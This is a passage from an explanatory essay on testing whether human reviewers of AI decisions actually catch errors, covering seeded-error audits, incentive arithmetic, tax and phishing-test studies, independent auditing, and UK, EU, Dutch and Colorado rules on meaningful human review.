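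A significant fraction of the callers cheated more when monitoring seemed weaker, as the model predicts. But a substantial proportion didn't respond, and the difference was related to how employees rated the way the company treated them in general. The inequality therefore describes only some reviewers well, and an employer has some influence over how many.

Tax authorities have tested the effect of warnings on a larger scale. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. The authorities thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The following year, they sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, threatening an audit with a probability of either 100% or 50%.

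Past audits and letters threatening an audit both led Danish taxpayers to declare more of the income that only they could report. Neither affected the income that employers and banks report directly to the tax authority. Evasion on that income was already close to zero, and most taxpayers had little other income to hide.

The benefits office could use the same approach for some errors. If software checks the income in each application against payroll records, catching a miscounted wage no longer depends on the reviewer's diligence. The office can then focus its tests on errors that only a person can find. The Danish letters are weaker evidence about how much a 1% seed rate would achieve, because they threatened a far higher chance of an audit.

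### Unpredictable tests, and lapses after them

The inequality applies to each case separately. If reviewers know that seeds arrive only on Mondays, the share of seeded cases is zero from Tuesday to Friday, so they have no incentive to check on those days. A fixed quota causes a similar problem, because a reviewer who knows there are ten seeds a month and has had all ten by the 20th can relax until the end of the month.

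The software should therefore give every case the same independent 1% chance of being a seed, regardless of how many seeds the reviewer has just had. The number of seeds will then vary, in most months between 4 and 16 per reviewer, so comparing reviewers fairly will take longer.

People may relax after a test, even when tests are random. In laboratory tax games, volunteers often paid less tax right after an audit, although the chance of another audit hadn't changed. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers' belief that two shells never land in the same place. The volunteers may also have been trying to win back what the audit cost them.

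Field studies of tax audits give mixed results. In *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior* (2015), DeBacker, Heim and colleagues found that American corporations became more aggressive in reducing their taxes for a few years after an audit, then less so. But in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (2023), Advani, Elming and Shaw found that individual British taxpayers reported more tax for at least five years after a random audit. Corporations with professional tax advisers may be better than individuals at judging when the next audit will come.

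An office can check its own data for such lapses. With a 1% seed rate, about 40% of seeds will arrive within 50 cases of the same reviewer's previous seed. If reviewers catch a noticeably smaller share of these than of later seeds, the software can raise the seed rate just after each test. It can keep the total number of seeds the same by lowering the rate slightly at other times.

### Tests without consequences

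Many employers already covertly test staff by sending them fake phishing emails, which imitate messages that trick people into clicking a harmful link. Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed one such programme at UC San Diego Health in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. The programme ran eight monthly campaigns in 2023, using ten different fake emails and sending each of more than 19,500 employees at most one a month.

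The organisation randomly assigned employees to five groups. In four of them, anyone who clicked the link in the email landed on a training page. The training was either general or about that email, and either plain text or an interactive exercise. In the fifth group, anyone who clicked saw only an error message. The click rate in the trained groups was on average 1.7 percentage points lower than in the untrained group.

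The wording of the email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about a change to vacation policy. A department that received the vacation email would have looked many times more careless than one that received the password email, even if their staff were equally careful. The benefits office has the same problem if some reviewers happen to get harder seeds.

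The training may have achieved little because few people paid attention to it. More than half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds, and employees completed the training in only 24% of cases. Employees who completed an interactive exercise were less likely to click on later emails than those who abandoned one, but they may already have been more conscientious.

The trial can't show whether the tests made people more careful, because every group received them. Management had also assured employees that their results would not affect their jobs, so anyone caught faced little beyond embarrassment. Under the incentive model, so small a penalty should change behaviour very little.

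If the software only explains a missed seed, a benefits reviewer could quickly close the explanation. The software can instead reopen the file and prompt the reviewer to find the document that shows the error before the next case appears. For a careful reviewer who misses two seeds a month, this takes only a few minutes.

### Passing the test without doing the job

A reviewer under pressure to catch errors may overturn too many decisions. If the reviewer thinks there is a chance q that the AI is wrong, overturning improves their expected score when

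q × credit for a catch > (1 − q) × penalty for a false alarm

If the office scores only catches, there is no penalty for a false alarm, and the slightest doubt is reason enough to overturn. If the penalty is a tenth of the reward for a catch, the reviewer should overturn when q is above about 9%. The office can apply such a penalty by planting correct decisions, but these take staff time to prepare. A reviewer with a normal false-alarm rate of 1% would wrongly overturn one in 100 of them, so planting a small number will reveal only reviewers who overturn far too often.

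Reviewers may also learn to recognise seeded cases. Someone who can spot them without reading the file can check only the ten seeds in 1,000 cases, approve the rest unread and still score 80%. Heavier penalties give reviewers more reason to look for whatever distinguishes the seeds.

The office can test whether experienced reviewers can tell seeds from real AI errors by showing them 50 of each, mixed together, and asking which are which. A reviewer who guessed would get about 50 of the 100 right, and would get 60 or more right less than 3% of the time. The test takes staff time, and the office can't reuse those 50 seeds in the same reviewers' queues.

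Reviewers may warn one another about a seeded error that several of them will receive. If giving everyone different errors is too much work, the office can reuse some and compare how often the first and last reviewers to receive each one catch it. If the later reviewers catch far more, they have probably been warned. Banning conversation about errors would be a mistake, because reviewers also need to tell each other about the AI's real faults.

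Tests can also draw effort away from work that nobody tests. *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* reports a field experiment in which researchers hired students to identify euro coins and monitored only the quality of that work. Monitoring improved quality only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh, but it made the students substantially less punctual either way. About 10% of the students stole from the researchers, and monitoring did not affect theft.

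Benefits reviewers might similarly catch more planted errors but stop returning applicants' calls. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in 1991 that when an employer can measure only part of a job, strong incentives for that part can do more harm than good. The office can vary the errors it plants and occasionally ask applicants about the service they received. It can also keep the stakes of the audits low, although that gives reviewers less incentive to check.

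Ranking reviewers against one another is even riskier. In a call-centre field experiment, Flory, Leibbrandt and List (2016, *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*) found that paying people based on their performance relative to colleagues raised productivity but also led to cheating and sabotage. An unexpected bonus reduced both. In the benefits office, a reviewer competing for first place would have a reason to keep quiet about an AI fault that colleagues hadn't noticed.

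### What happens when only overturns need explaining

The Polish employment service's algorithm shows how scrutiny can encourage rubber-stamping. It sorted job seekers into three categories by their answers to a multiple-choice interview. One question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 possible answers. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that 2% of unemployed people fell into the first category, 65% into the second and 33% into the third. People in the third category lost access to most job-market programmes, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, so a mistake could deprive someone of help.

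The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), drawing on Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), describes advisers who feared punishment for errors and seldom went against an algorithm. A handbook had told them that the system recorded every change they made. One adviser recalled a trainer, who had helped design the tool, telling staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would "have to explain themselves".

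The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that advisers changed fewer than 1 in 100 profiles. If the algorithm put even 5% of people in the wrong category, advisers corrected fewer than 1 in 5 of its mistakes.

An organisation can easily create the same incentive by accident. Suppose a senior reviewer at the benefits office examines every overturn but only 5% of approvals, and any mistake found brings the same blame. A reviewer who thinks there is a chance q that the AI is wrong risks blame with probability 1 − q by overturning and 0.05 × q by approving. Overturning is safer only if q is above about 95%, so even a reviewer who is 80% sure that a refusal is wrong is less likely to be blamed for approving it. Many organisations choose not to check approvals at all, and approving is then safer unless the reviewer is certain that the AI is wrong.

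Even without a formal check, reviewers who overturn a machine's answer take a risk that those who approve it don't. The EDPS notes that operators may decide against overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. *Between the Algorithm’s Recommendation and the Individual’s Will* similarly argues that a duty to justify can make it burdensome to depart from a machine's recommendation.

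The office can remedy this by re-reviewing approvals and overturns at the same rate and asking for reasons for both. Writing a 30-second reason for all 974 approvals would take a reviewer about eight hours a month. If the software instead asks for reasons on a random 10% of approvals, and only after the reviewer has decided, the time falls to about 50 minutes. The office loses some information about false alarms by examining fewer overturns, but can make up for this by pooling several months of results.

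Equal treatment alone might not have changed the Polish advisers' behaviour. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) groups the influences on such staff into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Recording changes was one influence among several, and nobody has measured how many more corrections advisers would have made without it.

### The dispute over covert testing

Supporters of covert tests argue that they serve the people affected by the decisions, because an applicant can't tell whether anyone read their file and an announced test measures only how reviewers work that day. Critics reply that secret tests treat staff as suspects and make them less willing to do the good work that no employer can fully enforce.

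*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) provides the best-known experimental support for this objection. One volunteer had 120 points and could give any number of them to another, who received double the amount given. The recipient could set a minimum or leave the choice open. With a minimum of 10 points, people gave 17.5 on average, compared with 23 without one. A minimum of 20 barely changed the average, which was about 25 with the minimum and 27 without it.

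Later experiments found a smaller problem. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the weaker forms of control with 476 participants and found that some people gave less, but usually not so much less that control failed. The game also differs from reviewing because its players were deciding how generous to be to the person who controlled them, whereas a benefits reviewer owes the review to an applicant who had no say in the tests. Some reviewers will take their resentment out on applicants, but there is less reason to expect it than in the game.

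Phishing tests give some evidence of how staff feel about being tested. Ho and colleagues cite interviews in which employees viewed the tests favourably and said the exercises helped them stay alert, though people who volunteer for interviews may like the tests more than other staff do. They also cite studies which found that repeated warnings caused stress and fatigue. The subject of a test can also cause offence. In December 2020, the web company GoDaddy sent staff a fake email offering a $650 holiday bonus, and it apologised after the test became public.

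If the programme is fully secret, it gives reviewers no incentive to check, because those who don't know that seeds exist will assume there are none. The office can therefore announce the programme, including the approximate seed rate and what happens after a miss, and keep only the timing and content secret. Employees at UC San Diego Health similarly knew about the simulations but not when they would come.

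Once an office announces the tests, it can no longer measure how reviewers worked before they knew about them. Some managers will therefore want a secret baseline month. It would give them a more accurate starting figure, but reviewers who discovered it later might not believe what the office told them about the rest of the programme. For most offices, losing that trust would be worse than starting with a score that is slightly too high.

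The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests recurring covert tests, or "mystery-shopping", with planted errors. It warns that monitoring can make staff less willing to question an algorithm openly, but says that how an organisation conducts and explains the monitoring can help prevent this. One way would be to ask reviewers to report AI faults through a channel separate from their scores.

### Feedback or punishment

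The evidence doesn't clearly favour either. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the programmers improved after seeing how their own solutions had turned out, whereas the hospital staff barely improved after training. Ho and colleagues also describe an experiment by Lain and colleagues in which phishing training worked no better than emails warning of consequences for future failures. That could mean threats work, or that any reminder does. In the coin experiment, only harsh penalties improved the work the researchers monitored.

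Punishing every miss would be unfair, because careful reviewers miss seeds too. At £125 a miss, the diligent reviewer who catches eight of ten seeds a month would lose £250. The office would do better to give feedback on each miss and reserve serious consequences for a pattern of misses that a careful reviewer would rarely produce.

For example, the office could start an inquiry when a reviewer catches four or fewer of ten seeds in a month. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 80% would score that low in about 0.6% of months, and one who checks nothing would do so every month. With ten reviewers at the 80% rate, the office would start a mistaken inquiry about once every 16 months, so it has to hear the reviewer's explanation before deciding anything.

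Reviewers can still gain from moderate slacking under a threshold like this. Someone who skips a quarter of their checks has a catch rate of about 60% and would trigger an inquiry in only 17% of months. If avoiding an inquiry is worth £1,000 to them, the added risk costs them about £160 a month, but skipping the checks saves them £250 worth of effort. Reviewers in this range are easier to detect with the longer records described in the previous section.

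The Dutch authority says organisations shouldn't punish reviewers for a mistake made when overruling the algorithm, but that incorrect decisions can still have consequences. Organisations would fit both statements if they gave feedback for single errors and opened an inquiry for a persistent pattern. The inquiry should count approvals and overturns equally, or it will recreate the Polish problem.

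### When the workload fails the test

Sometimes a reviewer couldn't have passed the audit because the caseload left too little time for proper checks. Suppose the routine work on each benefits case, including opening the file and recording the decision, takes seven minutes, and a proper check takes another four. A thousand cases a month then take 183 hours, but a full-time reviewer has about 150. The routine work leaves time to check only 500 cases. Even a reviewer who uses every available minute can catch no more than about 40% of the errors, and would trigger the inquiry in 63% of months.

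Daily targets make this worse. If falling behind costs the reviewer the equivalent of £3 for each extra check, the effort term in the inequality rises from £1 to £4, and the cost of a missed seed must rise from £125 to £500 to compensate. The office would then penalise reviewers both for missing errors and for taking the time to find them. The Dutch authority warns that targets can stop reviewers from taking enough time, and recommends timing the whole process with reviewers because no single number of minutes suits every kind of decision.

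Before blaming anyone, the office could test the effect of workload by giving some randomly chosen reviewers 800 cases each month instead of 1,000, at the same seed rate. At 800 cases, the routine work and a full check of everything take 147 hours. If catch rates rise for these reviewers, workload explains at least part of the problem. If they stay the same, the office should look at training, the information on the screen or the reviewers' habits.

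If five reviewers at a time had the lighter load, the office would get about 40 seeds a month from them and 50 from the other five. A rise from 40% to 80% would probably show within a month or two, but a ten-point rise could take more than a year to confirm.

If workload is the cause, the office needs two or three more reviewers to handle its 10,000 monthly cases. If it can't afford them, it should decide openly which cases won't get a full check, instead of letting each reviewer choose and then testing reviewers on the cases they skipped.

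## Who runs the audit, and what regulators ask to be shown

Planted errors, re-reviews and blind second opinions work only if the people running them want to find failures, and an organisation often has reasons not to. At four minutes a case, careful review of 10,000 decisions takes the benefits office's reviewers about 670 hours a month, which is more than four full-time staff can work. Skipped checks help a manager clear a backlog, but they harm applicants who were wrongly refused.

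An audit also leaves a record that can be used against the office. If a report shows a catch rate of 40%, a refused applicant's lawyer may obtain it and ask why the office kept issuing decisions. An office that has never measured its catch rate can still tell a court that a person reviewed every decision, so not measuring can seem safer until someone asks for proof that the reviews work.

Managers who can't avoid an audit can still influence the result by choosing which errors to plant. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of blatant errors and 30% of subtle ones, and 80% of the AI's real errors are subtle. The true catch rate is 42%. If the manager makes 80% of the errors in the seed library blatant, the office will score 78%, though no one has falsified a number.

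### When polluters stopped choosing their auditors

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had a similar conflict of interest. The state required many of them to submit pollution audits, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives:

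- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent technicians to repeat some of the measurements, a step known as back-checking.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, or fine airborne dirt. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

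The researchers introduced these changes together, so the comparison can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the back-checks. The plants also had reason to fear a regulator. If nobody acts on an honest audit of the benefits office, the audit reports may improve without any improvement in the reviews.

### Designing an independent audit of reviewers

If AI review followed the Gujarat design, the department under audit wouldn't choose its auditor. A regulator or a central audit body could keep a list of qualified auditors and assign them at random. All the audited organisations would pay into one fund, which would pay each auditor a fixed fee, so that an auditor who found many errors wouldn't lose the next contract.

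Unlike a pollution inspector, the auditor also needs the complete list of decisions and each file as it stood when the reviewer decided, in order to draw a fair sample. The auditor should choose the seeded errors too, and report the catch rate separately for each difficulty level. Someone inside the office has to know which cases are seeded, because the software must stop those cases before a letter goes out, but that person shouldn't answer to the reviewers' manager.

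Back-checks would need some redesign, because errors in benefits decisions are much rarer than violations were in Gujarat. More than half of the plants there broke the particulate limit, so repeating a few measurements would soon expose a false report. Suppose an office approves everything unread, and a lazy auditor receives 200 of its approvals, opens none of them and reports no errors. About four of the files should contain errors. A back-checker who reads 20 of the files has only a one-in-three chance of getting one with an error.

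Hiding known errors in the auditor's pile is more efficient, as the office can do with its senior reviewers. If five errors are hidden, a lazy auditor will miss all five, while an auditor who catches 80% of errors would miss all five in about one of every 3,000 audits.

A full external audit is unrealistic for many organisations. A large one could use an internal audit team that reports to the board. Two benefits offices could audit each other, which is cheaper, but each would have a reason to be lenient.

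### Dutch suggestions, and a demand for proof

European data-protection law restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect people. An organisation can't avoid the restriction by adding a person who merely approves the machine's answer, so regulators have had to explain what makes human involvement meaningful.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority's March 2025 consultation draft suggests that, besides running the covert tests with misleading outputs described earlier, organisations regularly give reviewers a case to decide without the algorithm. It treats the number of overturned decisions as a starting point for investigation, and that number alone can support little more.

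The draft also suggests that organisations using an algorithm to select people for further scrutiny, such as suspected fraudsters, can add randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select, so that reviewers can't assume everyone is suspicious. If reviewers recommend action against the same share of both groups, either the algorithm is no better than chance or the reviewers aren't checking. The added people are real, so the organisation would have to protect them from being investigated without grounds.

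None of this is compulsory. The authority says that the draft is not a checklist and that some of its questions won't apply to every process. It published the final version on 23 July 2025. The Dutch government notice *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (Digital Government, 2025) describes that version as examples and questions to help organisations. A one-paragraph summary, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (Digital Policy Alert, 2025), lists override rates among the monitoring metrics. It doesn't mention covert tests, but a summary that short could easily omit them.

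The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025), has also asked for proof of meaningful human intervention. In August 2025, it requested a plan covering the selection of people as risks. One condition was that a selection should have significant consequences only after such intervention. According to the Dutch tax office, the Belastingdienst, the authority was concerned that human intervention in the office's own selections was sometimes missing, or that the office had not yet been able to demonstrate it.

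Those are very different failings, but a log of approvals alone doesn't let an outsider tell them apart. A measured catch rate could have helped, though even a high one would not prove that a person had properly reviewed every selection.

### Spot checks in the UK

Since February 2026, UK law has allowed organisations to make more kinds of significant decision without human involvement, provided that they offer safeguards such as the right to contest the decision. If a reviewer only rubber-stamps a decision, it counts as automated, and the organisation owes the applicant these safeguards, which it may not have provided.

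The ICO consulted on draft guidance about what counts as meaningful human review. According to *Automated decision-making*, a summary by Leiu (2026) for the law firm Burges Salmon, reviewers must look at every decision about a person while it can still change, so occasional spot checks are not enough. For each decision, they must have the power to change it, understand the system and take the relevant data into account. The draft also stresses records of how and when a person was involved. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and a statutory code of practice was due later in the year.

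The objection to spot checks might seem to rule out random audits as well, but the two serve different purposes. In spot-checking, a person looks at a sample of the AI's decisions and the rest take effect without review. In spot-auditing, a person reviews every decision, and the organisation tests a sample of those reviews. For one benefits reviewer with 1,000 cases a month, the difference looks like this:

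| | Spot-check 5% of decisions | Review everything and audit the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that a person reviews | 50 | 1,000 |
| Wrong AI decisions among them | about 1 | 20 |
| Errors stopped at an 80% catch rate | about 1 | 16 |
| Time spent checking | about 3 hours | about 67 hours, plus the audit |

An organisation that spot-checks decisions can't satisfy the draft by calling this an audit, because the 950 people whose cases nobody reviewed still received automated decisions. An audit also can't certify each individual review. A catch rate near zero is strong evidence that reviews are a formality, but a rate of 60% doesn't show which applicants got a proper review.

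Current UK figures on human checking of automated outputs are mostly self-reported. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, cites a survey of organisations that use AI. In the survey, which did not test whether the checks caught anything, 84% said they checked automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported no oversight.

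The ICO also reports that only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data said in 2024 that they used automated decision-making. It notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" because a person is involved. If some of those people are rubber-stamping, the true share is higher than 1%, and the organisations have little reason to check.

### The EU's choice between checklists and tests

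Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring, credit scoring and public administration, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system when necessary.

Those conditions make good review possible, but an organisation could meet all of them and still have reviewers who approve everything. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved the dangerous command, even though they could have blocked it.

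For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 also prohibits anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although national or EU law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities. This requirement resembles double reading in breast screening. It does not specify whether the second person may see the first person's answer, a detail that made a difference in the English mammogram data.

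The high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, says most global companies must comply by December 2027, and complains that nobody has explained how to provide the oversight or enforce it.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways enforcement could develop. An auditor with a checklist would ask whether the organisation has told reviewers about automation bias, trained them, and given them a stop button. An empirical test would measure whether reviewers overseeing the system for a set time notice faulty outputs and override them correctly.

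Checklists are cheap, but an organisation can pass one even if its oversight doesn't work. Testing the oversight empirically is expensive and requires people trained in research methods. Results from one workplace may not apply to another, and it's unclear how often to repeat a test as the AI and the staff change. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since an organisation can always argue afterwards that it chose the best one available.

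They suggest combining the methods, for example by running an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result. Testing only in those cases would miss some of the worst offices, because one with excellent paperwork and reviewers who read nothing would clearly pass the checklist. It would be better to choose some organisations for testing at random, as tax authorities do with returns.

The cost of an audit also depends on what it is meant to find out. Checking whether reviewers catch errors at all takes a library of checked cases and a count of the errors they catch, while finding out which screen layout or explanation helps them most requires a controlled experiment, probably more than one. Once seeding is routine, the office doesn't have to decide when to repeat the test after an update, because the following months' results will reflect the change.

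### Colorado's presumption of influence

Colorado instead requires organisations to show that the AI did not determine the outcome. Its law on automated decisions, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers systems that "materially influence" decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and public benefits. The state's Attorney General adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. The rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

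Under the adopted text, quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), the state presumes that a system's score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person materially influenced a decision if the employer saw it before or during that decision. To rebut this, the employer needs evidence that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. Evidence that the employer has made a decision inconsistent with the AI's output also helps.

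One example in the rules is a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with records of that work. A manager who hires the AI's top-ranked candidate without looking at anything else can't rebut it.

If the employer fails to rebut the presumption, the law's duties apply, but that doesn't mean it discriminated against anyone. A rejected candidate must receive a disclosure within 30 days explaining what the system did, and can ask for a human review. The employer has to confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review, without help from AI, within 45. These reviews could reveal some errors, but only for candidates who request one, so their results would have the same bias as appeals.

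Colorado's presumption concerns whether reviewers defer to the AI, which is separate from whether they catch errors. In *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that a person who agrees with the AI may have reached the same conclusion independently. This is correct, so agreement rates need to be compared with decisions made without seeing the AI's output.

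How often reviewers disagree with the AI does not prove whether they are rubber-stamping its decisions. In the European Commission's experiment, the AI changed whom people chose even though they often went against its advice. An employer could also create disagreement by overturning a few cases at random. A careful reviewer with 50 cases and an accurate AI may never have a reason to overturn one.

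A decision that the reviewer recorded before seeing the score would be better evidence. The law firm Ogletree describes a draft of the standard that would have let employers rebut the presumption this way. Such a record also shows when the reviewer changed their mind after seeing the score, so an employer that collects it may end up proving that the score influenced the reviewer.

The Colorado Department of Law's August 2026 draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require the disclosure to describe the role of any human reviewer. In one example, a landlord tells a tenant that an employee reviewed the score and the data behind it. The draft would also prohibit misleading communications. If the landlord's own tests had shown that employees missed almost every error, it would be hard to make that statement in good conscience,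 and doing so might be unlawful.

The adopted rules were not yet final in early December 2026, according to Staney. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the AI company xAI sued in April over the law that SB 26-189 replaced. A court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* (2026) that human involvement counts under these rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A company could document all three without testing any reviewers.

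### Should the law require a measured catch rate?

None of these regimes requires an organisation to measure how many of the AI's errors its reviewers catch. Regulators require similar checks in other fields. Many European airports must retrain screeners who detect too few of the threat images inserted into X-ray scans, and American laboratories must re-examine a tenth of the cervical smears they call negative. Testing airport screeners is easier than testing reviewers of AI decisions, though, because people rarely disagree about what counts as a gun and many airports can use similar images.

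The main argument for requiring organisations to measure their catch rates is that they have reasons not to do it voluntarily. An office that publishes a 50% catch rate looks worse than one that has never checked, even if the second office's reviewers read nothing. If both had to measure, the first office would be at less of a disadvantage for publishing its rate.

For a large office, the work is considerable but manageable. If each seeded error takes an hour to prepare, the benefits office's 100 a month take 100 hours, or about 7% of its ten reviewers' working time.

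A small employer is in a much worse position. If its only reviewer handles 50 AI decisions a month, a 1% seed rate produces six seeds a year. Catching five of the six would be consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from 36% to almost 100%, and reaching 100 seeds would take about 17 years. Putting 100 seeds into one year would make them a seventh of the queue. Preparing them would take about 100 hours, while checking all 600 of the year's real cases, at four minutes each, would take only 40.

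Colorado's law applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits, as Zweifel-Keegan notes. California's rules exempt companies below certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue. Businesses already object to the cost of Colorado's rules, which don't require them to test reviewers. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complains that the state published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs and asks for at least twelve months to prepare.

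Small employers could share the work. If 40 of them used the same hiring system and each received six different seeds a year, the 240 results would be enough to estimate their combined catch rate to within about five percentage points. This would show whether typical users notice the system's mistakes, but it would show almost nothing about any one employer. Colorado's August draft already calls for developers to supply instructions for monitoring and human review, and a set of checked test cases would fit alongside them. But a developer that wrote its own test would have the same conflict of interest as a plant that hired its own auditor, so somebody else should choose the cases.

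A more serious objection is that organisations would run the test for show. They could announce the date, put their best reviewers on shift and plant obvious errors. A legal pass mark of 80% would encourage this. It would also be a poor measure of reviewers, because catch rates depend heavily on which errors the tester chooses. Careless reviewers could pass a test with easy errors while good reviewers failed a harder one.

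A better duty would require large organisations to measure and report the number and difficulty of their seeded errors, the false-alarm rate and how they chose the cases, without setting a pass mark at first. A regulator or independent auditor would supply some of the seeds without warning. If reviewers caught 85% of the organisation's own seeds but only 40% of the auditor's, either the organisation's were too easy or the auditor's were unusually hard. A third party could compare both sets with real errors to find out which.

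The law would also have to specify what follows a bad result. If a low catch rate leads straight to a penalty, organisations will focus on making the number look better, but if it never counts against them, they can record the same failure every year and do nothing about it. Colorado's law gives organisations 60 days to correct a violation before the Attorney General can act. A similar period could work for reviewers, as long as the organisation had to repeat the test at the end with seeds chosen by someone else. It would need to be longer than 60 days, because organisations need time to hire reviewers or reduce their caseload, and to collect enough seeds to show that the change worked.
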